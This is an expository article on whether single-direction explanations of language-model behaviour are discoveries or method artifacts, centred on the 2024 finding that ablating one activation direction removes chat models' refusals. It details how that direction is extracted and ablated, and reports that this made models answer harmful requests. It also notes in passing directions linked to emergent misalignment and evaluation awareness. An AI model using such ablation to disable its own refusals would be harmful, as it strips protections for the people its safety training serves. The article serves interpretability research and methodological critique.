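# Are one-dimensional explanations of model behaviors discoveries or artifacts of the method?

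## Directions in activation space and the claim that one controls refusal

A one-dimensional explanation of a language model's behavior traces the behavior to a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and producing the next word. The best-known example concerns chat models' refusal of harmful requests, which developers train into them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction in each model controls whether it refuses. Removing that direction largely stopped 13 chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

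It is debatable whether a claim like this describes the model or the researchers' procedure. Psychologists have had a similar argument for a century about whether general intelligence, which is calculated as a single number from many test scores, exists in the mind or is a product of the calculation.

### Activations, directions and how researchers find them

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called an activation. Each layer computes something from the activations and adds the result back to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

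An activation is a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a line through that space, given by a vector of length one. The projection of an activation onto a direction is a single number that measures how far along the line the point lies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trained model's activations as lying at different distances along thousands of directions at once, many of which correspond to features of the text that help with prediction.

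The idea that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space, now called the linear representation hypothesis, is older than chat models. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to 2013, when researchers working on word vectors noticed that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step led from male words to female ones. Two papers used the hypothesis's name in 2022, and 447 did in 2025. Lee and colleagues complain that much of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools and never tests it. There are also known exceptions, such as some models' placement of the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can describe.

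To find the direction for a behavior, researchers usually start with a contrast set. This is two groups of prompts that ideally differ in only one respect, such as requests a model refuses and requests it answers. They run the model on both groups, average the activations within each, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector, called the difference of means, points from one group toward the other. Researchers can also train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the group from a weighted sum of the activation's values, and use its weights as the direction.

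Researchers then use two interventions to test what a vector does. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes the activations' component along the vector.

Activations with only two numbers can illustrate these calculations. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 1), and two harmless ones produce (1, 0) and (3, −2). The averages are (5, 3) and (2, −1), so the difference of means is (3, 4). Its length is 5, because 3² + 4² = 25, and dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The projection of (4, 5) onto this direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. Ablation subtracts the direction multiplied by the projection, which gives (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12).

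| Request | Activation | Projection on (0.6, 0.8) | Activation after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | (4, 5) | 6.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| harmful | (6, 1) | 4.4 | (3.36, −2.52) |
| harmless | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (0.64, −0.48) |
| harmless | (3, −2) | 0.2 | (2.88, −2.16) |

Adding the full difference of means to the harmless activation (1, 0) moves it to (4, 4), whose projection of 5.6 falls within the range of the harmful activations' projections. After ablation, both groups have the same average, (1.76, −1.32), and only the spread within each group remains.

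The example also shows that several directions can separate the same two groups. The first number alone separates them (4 and 6 against 1 and 3), as does the second (5 and 1 against 0 and −2), and so do the projections in the table. Training a probe could produce any of these directions.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They compared differences of means with probes trained by logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier. The two kinds of vector classified statements about equally well, but intervening along the difference of means had a larger effect on which statements the models treated as true. The work on refusal adopted the difference of means.

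### The refusal experiments of 2024

Arditi and colleagues first tried to trace the individual components, such as neurons and attention heads, that produce a refusal, but got only a rough outline. They then turned to a simpler hypothesis. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, their April 2024 announcement, proposes that requests of many kinds, such as those about malware, fraud or physical harm, all lead to one intermediate feature, something like "should refuse", which triggers the refusal. If this bottleneck exists, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and injecting it should make the model refuse even harmless requests.

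The paper tests both predictions on 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For the contrast set, the team sampled 128 harmful instructions from three published collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. One harmful prompt asks for a guide to cheating in online exams, and one harmless prompt asks for two benefits of going to college. The team screened out harmful prompts that a model was unlikely to refuse and harmless prompts that it was likely to refuse, so harm and refusal went together in the remaining prompts.

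These two groups differ in more than harmfulness. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, point out that when the two halves of a contrast set come from separate sources, any other difference between the sources can also enter the difference of means. They built pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the phrase that should make the model decline. In Qwen3-4B, vectors from those pairs changed the model's tendency to decline more than vectors from unmatched sources did. The 2024 vectors therefore probably also reflected differences other than harmfulness. Their measured effects still stand, but this is a reason to be careful about what to call them.

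Subtracting averages gives one vector for each layer and each token position after the instruction. In Llama-3 70B, with 80 layers and at least five positions to choose from, that makes 400 candidates or more. The team kept one per model. They scored every candidate on 32 further harmful prompts and 32 further harmless ones, using the log-odds that the model opens its reply with a typical refusal phrase such as "I cannot". (Log-odds of zero mean even chances; positive values mean that a refusal is the likelier opening.)

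A candidate qualified only if adding it raised the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts above zero and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on those prompts. The team also excluded candidates from the network's last layers, where a vector might work simply by blocking the words of a refusal. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful prompts. They therefore selected the direction for the same effects that the paper later reports. This is legitimate because the final tests used fresh prompts, but the "single direction" is still the best-scoring candidate from a search.

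For the removal test, the team ablated the chosen direction throughout the network and gave each model 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Each model's refusal score is the share of its replies that contain any of 12 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Its safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classifies as safe. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

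The paper gives examples of how the two scores can disagree. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama-3 70B replied that there is none. That reply contains no refusal phrase and no harmful content, so it counts as compliance under the refusal score and as safe under the safety score. Other replies open with an apology and then supply the harmful material. A refusal score of 0.01 therefore does not mean that 99 replies in 100 were harmful, and the safety score better measures how much the behavior changed.

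In the addition test, the team added the difference of means while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models began to refuse these as well. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

Adding the vector had a much stronger effect in some models than in others. On the selection prompts, it brought the average log-odds of refusal to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, which makes refusal almost certain, but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, or about a 53 percent chance. The value is positive in all 13 models because a vector needed a positive value to be selected. Still, every model had a candidate that qualified, which the selection method did not guarantee.

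The results were less consistent on a second benchmark, HarmBench, where a separate classifier judged the replies to 159 harmful requests. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9 percent of the requests when it ran without its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. With that prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, the share was 4.4 percent. For Qwen 72B, the share was 79.2 percent without the system prompt and 78.0 percent with it.

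Arditi and colleagues could not fully explain the contrast, since giving two of the Qwen models the Llama-2 system prompt made little difference. They suggest that the model families respond differently to system prompts in general. Whatever the cause, Llama-2 had some way of withholding harmful answers that still worked after its "refusal direction" was removed.

#### Controls and stated limits

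An intervention that badly damages a model will also stop it refusing, so the team checked whether the altered models still worked. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.9 before the removal to 79.8 after it. Its score on a set of grade-school mathematics problems fell from 91.2 to 90.8. Most of the other models changed as little, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on the mathematics problems. But all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, losing between 1.0 and 5.9 points. The team thinks this is because many of its questions, such as those on conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

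Another check ruled out the possibility that the ablation merely prevented the model from producing refusal phrases. The ablated Llama-3 8B still repeated a refusal sentence word for word when asked.

The paper lacks a control in which a random direction is removed, but later work has largely filled this gap. Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with random vectors and saw no effect. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed up to ten random directions from Qwen 3 8B and 14B without changing their refusal rates. Only the smallest model in that study, with 1.7 billion parameters, became more compliant, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.22 to 0.45. Some of the effect of an ablation in small models may therefore come from damage to the model, but this is probably not a concern for larger ones.

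In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues looked for the directions from four chat models in the corresponding base models, which have not yet been trained to chat and only continue text, without refusing anything. In the base models too, activations on harmful prompts had a high cosine similarity with the direction (a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones), and activations on harmless prompts had a low one. This may be the most telling observation about the name "refusal direction". The team infers that safety training uses a representation that already exists. An equally natural reading is that the direction tracks harmfulness, which base models have reason to represent because it helps them predict text, and that chat models have learned to respond to it by refusing.

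The paper's main conclusion is that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", but its list of limitations is much more cautious. The finding may not hold for untested models, especially larger ones. The extraction method relies on heuristics and is probably not the best available, and the team describes the work as "more of an existence proof that such a direction exists". They consider all their measures of coherence flawed in some way. They also do not know what the directions mean. "Refusal direction" is a functional label, and the vectors could represent "harm", "danger", or something people have no word for.

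The caution about other models was justified. When Winninger removed the difference of means from Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the models answered only 7 and 6 percent of harmful requests.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for the rest. It helps to give them names:

- Separation: projections on the direction differ between requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers.
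- Production: adding the direction makes the model refuse.
- Removal: ablating the direction stops the model from refusing.
- Uniqueness: no other direction does these things.

The experiments support separation, which is the easiest of the four to establish. In the toy example above, three different directions separated the groups perfectly, and a space with thousands of dimensions allows many more such directions. The April 2024 announcement reports that harmful and harmless activations separate along their first principal component, the direction in which the pooled activations vary most, and that beyond a certain depth this component coincides with the difference of means. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* calls this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. But when two well-separated clusters are pooled, the line between them will usually be the direction of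 greatest variation, whatever the clusters consist of. Separation doesn't depend on refusal either, since the direction also separates the two kinds of request in base models, which refuse neither.

A direction can separate two groups of activations without producing the behavior that distinguishes them. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which a probe can detect, from its use in producing the output, which only an intervention can test. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much the directions that work best for each purpose differ. They constructed a continuous family of directions. At one end is a direction tuned to separate the groups, taking into account the spread within each group, and at the other is the plain difference of means. They tested each direction as both a probe and a steering vector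 in three models and for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. To keep the comparison fair, they scaled every vector to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

The best probe was never the best steering vector. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means. Refusal was not among the concepts tested, but the result is a reason not to assume that the direction that detects X is also the direction that causes X.

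Arditi and colleagues tested directly whether adding the vector causes refusal and whether removing it prevents refusal, using prompts that had played no part in choosing the vector. These tests are the paper's main achievement. Adding the vector caused refusal in all 13 models, though the effect was uneven. Removing it prevented refusal, with the large exception of Llama-2 models given a system prompt.

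"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" does not test whether the direction it finds for each model is the only one that controls refusal. The search kept the best-scoring candidate, but others may also work. The paper plots the scores of every candidate for Llama-3 8B, but all of them are differences between mean activations on the same two groups of prompts, so directions that cannot be computed this way were never tested.

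If removing a direction stops a model from refusing, that shows the model relied on the direction, but not that it was the only one carrying the relevant information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores the same yes-or-no fact y twice, as the pair (y, y), and a probe that happens to use the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If the later layers read the first number, performance collapses, yet a new probe fitted to the altered activations recovers the fact from the second number without loss.

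The same thing happened in trained networks. Jiang ablated probe directions in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets nest. In one model, ablation reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, but a refitted probe still recovered the nesting depth perfectly.

In the two-copy example, a difference of means would work better than a probe. It would be (1, 1), and ablating it would erase both copies. But this erasure is guaranteed only at the place in the network where the means were computed. Arditi and colleagues computed their vector at one place and removed it everywhere, and harmful and harmless requests may not differ along the same direction at every layer. So information about harm could have survived the ablation in their models too, in a form that the later layers did not use.

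Later studies have looked for further directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions with a large shared component. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that five dimensions do not capture all of refusal outside safety contexts.

### When a finding is an artifact

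The question extends beyond refusal. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, sycophancy, hallucination, persuasion, pessimism and political perspective. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a direction for the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow harmful task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a direction for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

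In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the time. Some regions of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the pictures. The analysis had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look responsive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so that it has learned nothing. When the model is given 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe on its activations still predicts better than chance whether a sentence is positive or negative. The probe can do this because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains. A researcher who saw only the probe's accuracy might conclude that the network represents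 sentiment.

The salmon and the random network are extreme cases, because the mechanism in question was certainly absent. Something inside a trained chat model certainly produces refusals, but how it is organized is in doubt. This case needs a broader definition, under which a finding is an artifact to the extent that the method would have returned it even if the model were organized differently.

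How strongly a result supports the claim that a single direction controls refusal depends on the rival explanation. Suppose the rival is that several directions control it. The strength of the evidence is the probability of the result if one direction controls refusal, divided by its probability if several do. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is good evidence for a single direction. If both are 0.9, the result favors neither explanation. A comparison with a randomized network can rule out that the method finds directions in noise, but it cannot rule out that a trained model has five mechanisms where the researcher reports one.

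An artifact in this sense can still be true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right when the room is at 20 degrees, but its reading is no evidence of the room's temperature. Similarly, refusal in some model may really be one-dimensional even though the method used to find this would have given a one-dimensional result either way.

The refusal experiments give mixed results by this standard. The method did not guarantee the ablation's effect. Random directions mostly have no such effect, and in two of the newer Qwen models the ablation largely failed. However, the method would have produced a single direction in any case. Subtracting one average from another gives one vector, and it would have done so even if refusal in Llama-3 had run through five separate directions.

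## Why comparing two groups returns one direction

Subtracting averages is one way to compare two groups of activations. A more general way is to measure how each number in the activation varies with the label "harmful" or "harmless". The standard measure is covariance, and it gives a single vector in the same direction as the difference in averages.

### What a yes/no label can pick out

Let Z be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and let p be the share of harmful prompts. Take any one of the numbers in the activation, X, with average m₁ on harmful prompts and m₀ on harmless ones. The covariance of X and Z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product XZ equals X on harmful prompts and 0 on the rest, so its average is pm₁. The average of X is pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, and the average of Z is p. This gives

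Cov(X, Z) = pm₁ − p[pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every number in the activation, so the list of covariances is the difference of means multiplied by that factor. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the difference of means was (3, 4) and half the prompts were harmful, so the factor is 0.25 and the covariances are 0.75 and 1. The derivation doesn't depend on how the model produces refusals. The harmful activations could form one cluster, fifty clusters or a ring, and their covariance with a yes/no label would still be one vector.

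Comparing more groups can give more directions, but k groups give at most k − 1, because two averages determine a line and three determine a plane. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah et al., 2022) compared masculine, feminine and neutral words, and two vectors covered all the differences between the three averages. The limit depends on how the researcher labels the data. Someone who sorted harmful prompts into ten topics and kept the harmless ones as an eleventh group could get up to ten directions, some of which might reflect only differences in topic.

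*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear probes also depend on the difference of means. Once two groups have the same average activation, no linear probe predicts the label with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions, and the theorem covers every convex loss, including those researchers normally use to train linear probes.

If two groups have the same average activation, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. A linear probe's average score over a group equals its score at the group's average activation, so both groups have the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average penalty over each group's scores is at least the penalty at their average, so replacing every score with that average can't increase the loss. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal for every convex loss, the two groups must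 have the same average activation.

So if a researcher removes the difference of means and trains a new linear probe on the same prompts, the theorem guarantees that the probe will fail to distinguish the two groups. This failure therefore doesn't confirm that there was only one direction to find.

### Three mechanisms that look like one

Suppose a model has three perpendicular features, for malware, fraud and physical harm, and each can trigger a refusal on its own. Each harmful prompt activates exactly one feature, at strength 3, and harmless prompts activate none. The harmful prompts are split equally among the three features. The difference of means is then (1, 1, 1), which has length √3, or about 1.73.

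| Prompt | Activation | Projection on the difference of means | Activation after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| malware | (3, 0, 0) | 1.73 | (2, −1, −1) |
| fraud | (0, 3, 0) | 1.73 | (−1, 2, −1) |
| physical harm | (0, 0, 3) | 1.73 | (−1, −1, 2) |
| harmless | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

One direction separates the groups perfectly, but it is not any of the three features, and its cosine similarity with each is 0.58. After this direction is ablated, both groups average (0, 0, 0), and a second linear search finds no direction that separates them. The last column still shows all three features, because each kind of harmful prompt has its highest value in a different coordinate. Whether the model would still refuse depends on how its later layers use those values.

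In a second model, a single refusal feature puts every harmful prompt at exactly (1, 1, 1). The difference of means is the same, the projections are again 1.73 and 0, and a probe again finds nothing after ablation. None of these observations distinguishes the two models.

The two models do differ in how the harmful activations spread around their average. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho et al., 2026) writes the covariance of two pooled groups as a sum of two terms. One is the average spread within the groups, and the other depends only on the difference of means and always has one dimension. The spread within groups fills a plane in the first model and is zero in the second. Taking only the difference of means discards this spread, so it can't distinguish the two models.

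A principal component analysis of the pooled activations uses both terms. In the three-feature model, the variance is 0.75 along the difference of means and 1.5 along any direction perpendicular to it within the space of the three features, so the first principal component is not the difference of means. In the real models, the two coincide beyond a certain depth, according to the April 2024 announcement of the refusal work. That is evidence against this exact arrangement, but adding a fourth feature that every harmful prompt activates at strength 2, perhaps the writing style of the collections the prompts came from, restores the agreement. The variance along the difference of means rises to 1.75, which makes it the first principal component even though there are still three mechanisms.

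The groups can still differ after ablation in ways the theorem doesn't rule out. A rule based on an activation's distance from the origin still separates them perfectly, since every harmful activation lies at distance 2.45 and every harmless one at 0. A linear rule set by hand can also do well. Calling a prompt harmful when the first number in its activation is below −0.5 flags two thirds of the harmful prompts and no harmless ones, which is right five times in six when the groups are equally large. Training with a convex loss would not produce this rule, because its gains in accuracy don't reduce the loss.

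Comparing whole groups can also miss differences that appear in subgroups, which is a bigger gap. A probe trained only on the malware prompts and the harmless ones would separate (2, −1, −1) from (0, 0, 0). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) found this problem in chest X-rays. The study used the erasure method LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube. Across all the images, a probe for chest tubes then did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The equivalent check for refusal would be to remove the general direction and then search again within one kind of harmful request.

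### Why iterative removal finds more directions

Although comparing two groups can yield only one direction, a well-known method for the same task, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), often reports dozens. INLP, introduced in *Null It Out* by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), trains a linear probe to predict a property, removes the direction of the probe's weights from the data, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe beats guessing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to gender in word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language systems assign to words. After 35 rounds, a probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" encode gender.

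This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a probe's weight vector is generally not the difference of means, so removing the probe's direction leaves the two averages apart. Suppose the first number in an activation is a signal (1 for harmful prompts, 0 for harmless ones) plus noise, and the second number is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). But the groups differ on average only in the first number, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Removing the probe's direction turns this difference into (0.5, 0.5). A second probe can still pick up the signal, now mixed with noise, so INLP returns two directions for a single feature.

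Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the gender experiment but removed the difference of means instead. One removal lowered the accuracy on male and female words to 50.6 percent, a drop that took INLP 14 rounds. They point out that INLP's probes were support vector machines, which place the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the groups. Only the activations nearest the gap affect that boundary, while every activation affects the means.

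They also tested whether the extra directions had anything to do with gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had reported that INLP also raised the word vectors' agreement with human judgments of word similarity, from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the improvement came after the 8th round, when little linear information about gender was left. Removing the difference of means and then 34 random directions raised agreement to 0.478 on average, so at least for this effect, the later INLP directions were hardly better than random ones.

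The gap between the methods grows with the number of groups. *LEACE* compares them on 18 parts of speech in BERT. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, as the k − 1 limit implies, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still identify parts of speech better than chance. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured how such removals affect BERT's word prediction, which was initially 94 percent accurate. For a set of 41 grammatical relations, INLP removed 779 directions and accuracy fell to 9 percent. Removing 779 random directions reduced it to 5 percent, so the drop under INLP doesn't show that the model relies on grammar. When they instead removed one difference of means for each relation, accuracy fell to 79 percent, while removing the same number of random directions left it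 at 94 percent, which showed that the grammatical information mattered.

Neither INLP nor the difference of means reliably counts a model's mechanisms. In the three-feature model, a probe that leaves the widest gap has weights (1, 1, 1), the same as the difference of means, so INLP stops after one round. If half the harmful prompts instead concern malware and a quarter each concern fraud and physical harm, the difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.75, 0.75). The widest gap is still in the same place, so the first probe still has weights (1, 1, 1). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (0.5, −0.25, −0.25), so INLP finds a second direction in the next round. The model has three mechanisms in both cases, and only the researcher's selection of prompts differs.

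### The first principal component of paired differences

Another common method pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one, subtracts the activations within each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences as the direction. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of its inputs first, which here would remove whatever difference all the pairs share. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) avoids this by reversing a random half of the differences so that they average out to about zero. A principal component also has no sign, since v and −v account for the same variation. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, therefore compares the two groups' average projections onto the vector and flips it if it points toward the wrong group.

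In the three-feature model, the paired differences are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). When the three are equally common, they vary equally in every direction, so the first component is arbitrary. If the software subtracts the average, the first component is perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), and the two groups have the same average projection on it. When half of the prompts concern malware, the method with random reversals returns (1, 0, 0), the malware feature alone.

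| Method | Result with equal shares | Result with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (rescaled) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Widest-gap probe | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| First principal component of paired differences | arbitrary | (1, 0, 0) |
| Number of directions INLP removes | 1 | 2 |

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the simplest case, in which every pair differs by the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector, while principal component analysis and classifiers often do not. Principal component analysis also ranks further components, which could reveal more dimensions, but a researcher who keeps only the first component loses this advantage.

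### What else enters the direction

A probe can also succeed by learning something other than the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can only learn them by memorizing each word's label.

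A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, so it memorized many of the random labels. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. The network was slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels but far less selective, so its accuracy was weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

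*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a probe's success on random labels doesn't always come from the probe itself, because the activations may already contain what it needs, such as the identity of each word. Researchers still use random-label controls, adapted to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes relied only on an activation's position in the model's chain of reasoning. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position lowered the scores of all 50 probes in the main analysis, so the probes had learned more than position.

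Memorization is a serious concern for refusal directions because the sets of prompts being compared are small. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate 128 prompts from 128 others perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe that perfectly separates the prompts it was fitted on may therefore have memorized them, and only its accuracy on new prompts can show whether it found a general difference between the two groups.

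Control tasks cannot detect a property that really differs between the groups. Any such property contributes to the difference of means in proportion to the average gap between the groups. Suppose the model also has a feature, again of strength 3, for prompts phrased as commands, and that 80 percent of harmful prompts and 30 percent of harmless ones activate it. It adds an entry of 3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.5 to the difference of means, more than any of the three refusal features contributes. The resulting direction would work just as well on new prompts from the same collections. Matched pairs of prompts, like those Itai and colleagues built, remedy this problem.

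Comparing means can also cause the opposite error, which is to miss a feature that matters. A feature that takes the value 3 on half the harmful prompts, −3 on the other half and 0 on harmless ones averages 0 in both groups, so it doesn't affect the difference of means, however much the model depends on it.

### Why the difference of means works so well

The method is popular for good reason, since it has no settings to tune and averages are accurate even with few prompts. With 128 prompts in each group, the random error in the vector is typically about an eighth as long as the distance between an activation and its group's average. The main statistical weakness is that a few extreme activations can distort an average. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a kind of median that resists this, but it requires too much computation in high-dimensional spaces.

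The signal-and-noise example also suggests why the difference of means often steers better than a probe, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment. Steering along the probe's weights, (1, −1), would also change the second number, which has nothing to do with harmfulness. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, likewise notes that classifier weights can filter a signal without representing it. Some methods use both. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one for truthfulness that uses probes to choose which attention heads to change, then shifts those heads along the difference of means.

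The choice of direction matters less for predicting whether steering will work at all. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared the difference of means with the directions found by two kinds of classifier on 36 datasets. The three directions differed, but for each one, steering was more reliable when the two groups were better separated along it.

A single direction works less well for properties with more than two values. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on concepts with many instances, such as animals and countries. Subspaces shifted away from the origin steered more reliably than single directions, though much of the advantage came from the shift, which was the average activation of the concept's examples. Even for two-valued properties, averages are not always best. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also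 steered with filters that retain many directions to different degrees, and these filters produced the intended kind of text more often than three methods based on averages.

The best theoretical argument for the difference of means comes from a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE. A researcher doesn't know how the model computes a concept from its activations, and the model's concept may not quite match the researcher's labels. The post assumes only that the model computes some weighted sum of the activation's values, and that this sum could predict the labels better than a constant guess. By the same reasoning as in the LEACE theorem, every such sum must be higher on average in the group labeled as having the concept, so adding the difference of means to an activation always raises the sum.

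No other direction has this guarantee. In the three-feature model with equal shares, adding (1, 0, 0) would work if the model used only the malware feature. But a model with the weights (−1, 3, 1) would also satisfy the assumption, since its weighted sum averages 3 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. Adding (1, 0, 0) would lower that sum by 1, while adding (1, 1, 1) would raise it by 3. EleutherAI later extended the argument from adding a direction to erasing one.

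This is a strong reason to steer with the difference of means, but it also makes successful steering weaker evidence for a single mechanism. The guarantee holds for every weighted sum that meets the assumption, and there can be several. If the model has three separate triggers for refusal, one for each feature, adding (1, 1, 1) raises all three.

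## What steering and ablation can establish

Researchers usually defend a probe against doubts by showing that adding its direction produces the behavior and ablating it stops the behavior. These interventions are better evidence than the probe's accuracy because they show that later layers respond to the direction. They are much weaker evidence that only one direction matters, because of how researchers score the behavior.

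### One score has one gradient

Refusal experiments usually reduce a reply to a single number, such as the log-odds that it opens with a refusal. Call this number f. It depends on the activation x, and its gradient g lists how fast f rises as each of the activation's values rises. For a small change v in the activation,

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + g · v,

where g · v multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. If v is perpendicular to g, the sum is zero and f barely changes. So at any one input, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, one direction changes the score and the 4,095 directions perpendicular to it do not. This is true of any smooth score, however many mechanisms produce the behavior. Larger changes can have effects that this approximation leaves out.

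Averaging over many prompts still gives a single best direction for a small push, because the average change in f is the average gradient times v. Several dimensions show up only when a researcher compares the gradients of different inputs.

Engineers who simplify simulations with hundreds of input parameters have a method for counting the dimensions that affect a function f. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) describes the method. It computes the gradient g of f at many inputs, forms a matrix from each gradient whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ, and averages the matrices. The eigenvectors of this average outer product are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of f along its eigenvector. The number of eigenvalues above zero is the number of dimensions that affect f on those inputs.

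If f depends on x only through a single projection, even in a very nonlinear way, all its gradients lie along one line. Only one eigenvalue is above zero, and one gradient is enough to find the direction. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) gives an opposite example, the squared length of x, which depends equally on every dimension and for which all the eigenvalues are equal. Its gradient at any single input is still one vector, pointing away from the origin.

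The three-feature model of refusal works the same way. Let f be the largest of the three features, so that any of them can trigger a refusal. The gradient is (1, 0, 0) on malware prompts, (0, 1, 0) on fraud prompts and (0, 0, 1) on prompts about physical harm. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, the average gradient is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which points the same way as the difference of means. The average outer product has ⅓ in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, so it has three equal nonzero eigenvalues, which is the correct number of dimensions.

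Interventions on this model look like evidence for one dimension:

| Prompt | f before | f after adding (1, 1, 1) | f after adding (5, 0, 0) | f after ablating the direction of (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| malware (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| fraud (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| physical harm (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| harmless (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

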